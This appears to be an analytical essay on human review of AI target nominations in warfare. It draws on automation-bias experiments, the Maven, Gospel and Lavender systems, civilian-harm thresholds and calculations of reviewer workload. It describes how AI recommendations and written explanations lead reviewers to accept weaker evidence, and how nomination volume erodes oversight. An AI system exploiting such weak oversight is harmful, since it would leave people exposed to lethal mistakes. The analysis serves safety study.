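The TADMUS program's basis-for-assessment panel listed evidence for and against each assessment, and people reviewing machine-nominated targets could have a similar display. The research on AI advice suggests that how a display presents evidence matters a great deal.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 members of the British public whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words that included misleading clues. Some participants had no AI help, and some explored evidence and uncertainty without receiving a recommendation. Others received an AI recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring alternative interpretations. The AI was right 70% of the time.

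Average accuracy was about the same in all the groups, but their mistakes differed. Benk and Miller measured how much evidence people needed before they said yes, using the criterion *c* from signal detection theory:

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A lower *c* means the person accepts a theme on weaker evidence.

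| AI help | Change in *c* compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | −0.19 (p = .002) |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 (p < .001) |
| Recommendation with a tool for exploring alternatives | −0.21 (p < .001) |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (p = .137) |

Suppose a person's ability to tell real themes from false ones, *d′*, is 1. At the study's baseline criterion of 1.16, he would accept about 5% of false themes and 25% of real ones. If an explained recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.34, he would accept about 9% of false themes and 37% of real ones. The extra hits might be worth the extra mistakes in a word puzzle, but in targeting, each mistake would mean accepting a person or building that was not a legitimate target.

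People who could use the exploring tool to examine other interpretations still said yes on weaker evidence than people without AI, perhaps because they had already seen the recommendation. This weakens the case for adding a crystal ball check after a nomination. However, they had no training in critical thinking, and a trained reviewer might use such a tool better.

Hiding the recommendation looks more promising, but the experiment does not firmly establish that it works better. The group that saw only evidence did not differ significantly from the group without AI, but this does not show that it differed from the groups that saw recommendations. Exploring the evidence also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who received only a recommendation.

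A written argument from the machine may be worse than none. In a study of tutoring decisions, *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people followed wrong AI suggestions more often when the suggestions came with written reasoning (p = .004). Highlighting the relevant passages in the original text had no significant effect (p = .48). This suggests that it is better for a machine nominating a target to mark the vehicle in a dated image than to write a paragraph on why it is a missile launcher.

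People also need to be able to check the evidence quickly. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A reviewer can check one marked image in seconds, but he may accept a summary of 200 phone calls without checking the list.

### Machine-generated counterarguments

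Software could also take over part of the crystal ball exercise by listing ways a nomination might be wrong. This would save the reviewer time and might suggest explanations he would not have thought of. There is little direct evidence on whether it would improve his decisions.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) tested a related method. Participants judged moral dilemmas, then watched a recorded video of ChatGPT producing arguments against their judgment from five perspectives. The researchers told them the AI had not determined that they were wrong. That instruction would be useful in a military version, because a reviewer might otherwise treat the objections as a second machine verdict. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, so such an experiment can measure whether people change their minds but not whether they become more accurate.

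Automatic objections would have their own weaknesses. If the same system wrote the nomination and the objections, both could depend on the same false report. A reviewer who saw five objections to every nomination might also learn to ignore them. A fairer test would include some nominations known to be right and others known to be wrong, and count how often the objections led reviewers to change their decisions about each kind.

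### Nomination systems in use

The US military's Maven Smart System uses computer vision, machine learning and combined data to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that twenty people using it in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. They also cite a Bloomberg report from March 2026 that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the war against Iran. It reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

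These figures cover speed and staffing, but not how many people reviewed each nomination, how long they took, what evidence they saw or how many nominations they rejected. A hundredfold reduction in staff may leave fewer people who could notice a mistake, though many of the original 2,000 probably did other work.

*Iran conflict as a testing ground for AI warfare systems*, by the analyst Kozlowskyj (2026), calls the campaign the first large-scale use of generative AI targeting against a sovereign state. But Kahn and colleagues describe Maven in terms of computer vision and combined data, so it is unclear how much of the targeting depended on generative AI.

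Israel has used two systems, the Gospel and Lavender, to help generate targets in Gaza. According to the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Israeli officials credited the Gospel with greatly raising the number of sites they could target, from 50 a year. Lavender has caused more controversy because it helps to select people.

The main dispute is over how carefully people reviewed Lavender's suggestions. *Black Box Warfare* refers to reports that the system identified more than 37,000 targets in the first weeks of the war and that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment at Schneier on Security. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of such short reviews were probably incorrect. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they attribute how Lavender was used to the confidence levels commanders chose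 to accept.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a commander can accept low confidence while his staff also review quickly. Time-stamped records of the reviews would help settle the question. The time spent on each review matters because there were 37,000 names. One person spending 20 seconds on each would need about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At three minutes each, the reviews would take 1,850 hours, or 231 such days.

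Software has also supplied some of the evidence about civilians. An NZ Herald article, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Israeli military estimated how many civilians a bombing might harm by combining image recognition on drone footage with counts of phones connecting to cell towers. A reviewer would need to know how the software handled people without working phones, because missing them would make a strike look safer than it was.

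The same article describes a change in how many civilian deaths commanders would accept. Tal Mimran, a former military legal adviser, said the limit in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organization, cited soldiers' testimony that the limit rose to about 15 civilians for a low-level Hamas member during the Gaza war. If that testimony is accurate, a reviewer could correctly confirm a target's identity and still approve a strike that killed many civilians. Critical-thinking training addresses factual mistakes and would not change the limit.

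### Sixty nominations an hour

A simple calculation shows what careful checking would cost. Suppose that software produces 60 nominations an hour and that a trained reviewer needs three minutes to ask how each could be wrong and look for an answer. This is an optimistic figure, since the crystal ball exercise took up to about five minutes in class. The total is

60 × 3 = 180 minutes of work for every hour of nominations.

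Three reviewers working without a break could keep up. One reviewer could check only 20 nominations, a third of the total, and would need to choose which ones. He could use the quick test, which reserves further thought for cases where there is time, a mistake would have serious consequences, and something is unfamiliar or wrong. An hour's nominations might divide as follows.

| Nominations | Number | Check? |
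|---|---|---|
| The opportunity will pass in less than three minutes | 12 | No |
| There is time, but a mistake would do little harm | 16 | No |
| There is time and a mistake would be serious, but nothing looks unusual | 12 | No |
| There is time, a mistake would be serious, and something looks unusual or doubtful | 20 | Yes |

The last group might include a nomination that depends on one informant, or a house where recent images show children. The 16 low-risk cases might include an abandoned vehicle in open country.

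Sorting also takes time. If the reviewer spends 20 seconds deciding which group each nomination belongs to, he uses 20 minutes of the hour and has time for only 13 checks. If he needs a full minute, he has no time left to check anything. Software could do some of the sorting, for example by flagging nominations based on old images or a single source, but the reviewer would then depend on software to identify which machine nominations to doubt.

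#### What the test leaves unchecked

The 12 serious cases that look ordinary are the greatest concern, because a false nomination can fit a familiar pattern perfectly. Suppose six of the 60 nominations are wrong and a three-minute check exposes half of the wrong nominations it is used on.

- If the reviewer picks 20 nominations at random, he will examine two of the six wrong ones on average and catch one.
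- If wrong nominations tend to look unusual, so that four of the six fall into the group he checks, he will catch two on average.
- If wrong nominations tend to look ordinary and only one falls into that group, he will catch one every two hours. He would have done better by choosing at random.

He could therefore use some of his checks on a random sample of the cases that the quick test would skip. At five of these checks an hour, he would complete 40 in an eight-hour shift. Even if he found nothing wrong and his checks caught every error, the error rate in the other 35 skipped nominations an hour could still be as high as about 7%, or roughly 20 wrong nominations per shift, at the usual 95% confidence level. His superiors would at least learn from the sample if the rate were much higher.

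The quick test needs another change before it suits this work. Under the test, a naval officer who has run out of time acts on his best current assessment, because he could lose his ship by waiting. A reviewer who followed the same rule would approve the 12 most hurried nominations without checking them. Unless the target is about to attack someone, it is safer to withhold approval when there is no time for a check, although some genuine targets will escape as a result.

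### Why the training might transfer

The most relevant measurement comes from the Navy experiment at Newport, where officers had to list evidence against an assessment the experimenters had chosen, much as a reviewer has to question a conclusion he did not reach himself. Trained officers found more such evidence than controls, even when they agreed with the assessment.

Applying this result to machine nominations requires several inferences, because the assessments came from people, the officers had the evidence in front of them, and the Newport experimenters asked for contrary evidence. Nobody measured whether trained officers would reject more false nominations from software, or whether they would also reject more good ones.

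The nature of the work gives the inference some support. Nominations depend on the kind of assumptions the course taught officers to expose, such as that a phone still belongs to the same person or that nobody has moved into a building since the last image. The course also taught officers to explain contrary evidence and not just collect it, which could keep them from dismissing sound advice. Many nominated targets are buildings or other fixed sites, which allow far more time for checking than an aircraft closing at 8 miles a minute.

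The recent experiments also suggest that military reviewers already have some skepticism of AI that training could build on. Cadets usually kept a correct answer when the AI contradicted it, and the Israeli personnel trusted the AI less than they trusted human officers. The main task of training might be to direct that skepticism toward doubtful nominations, since a reviewer who distrusts every machine equally will reject good advice along with bad.

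Researchers could test the training directly by randomly assigning some reviewers to it and giving all reviewers a long queue of nominations, a few of them deliberately false. They would also vary the pace and whether reviewers could see the underlying evidence. They would need to count wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately, because training that made people reject everything would catch every false nomination.

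### What could defeat it

The number of nominations alone could prevent trained reviewers from using what they had learned, and rare mistakes make this worse. If one nomination in 100 is wrong, a reviewer who spends three minutes on each will see a wrong one every five hours, on average. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, cites an argument that human control can weaken as AI improves, because people who mainly monitor a display lose attention and eventually skill. This prediction is based on reasoning, and the experiments on cadets and trainees were too short to test it.

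The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that a late human override is the least reliable way to correct a system's errors in combat, because time is short and the decision may be irreversible. If so, testing the software and setting its limits before a war would prevent more mistakes than training the final reviewer. But militaries can do both, and a reviewer may know of a change on the ground that the designers could not have anticipated.

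Hidden evidence obstructs review more completely. A trained reviewer who cannot see the sources can ask good questions, but only someone with access can answer them. If each answer takes an hour, the reviewer can realistically question only a few nominations a day. Secrecy may sometimes justify withholding a source's name, but the display could still show the type of source, its date and whether a second source agrees.

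Institutional pressure could defeat the training even when reviewers can see the evidence. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that people have less opportunity to deliberate when a military associates success with the speed and scale of its targeting. Kahn and colleagues add that procedures might instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. A reviewer who approved a bad nomination because of such procedures would be following orders, and a course in critical thinking would not change the procedures.

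Shereshevsky sees a further danger even in correct nominations. In his example, human analysts might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. The laws of war permit but do not require attacks on lawful targets, and armed forces have often held back partly because they could not find or strike everything. He and Yuval Shany argue that faster nomination weakens this restraint and could lead to much greater destruction even if every strike is legal. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and says it is an open question whether armies would destroy less without such systems.

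They suggest that the law could allow strikes that rely on these systems only against high-value targets. This would also make careful review more practical, though Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" would be hard to define. If the rule cut nominations from 60 an hour to 15, a single reviewer could spend three minutes on each and have 15 minutes left for the difficult cases. A commander could get the same effect without a change in the law by approving only as many nominations as his staff had time to check.
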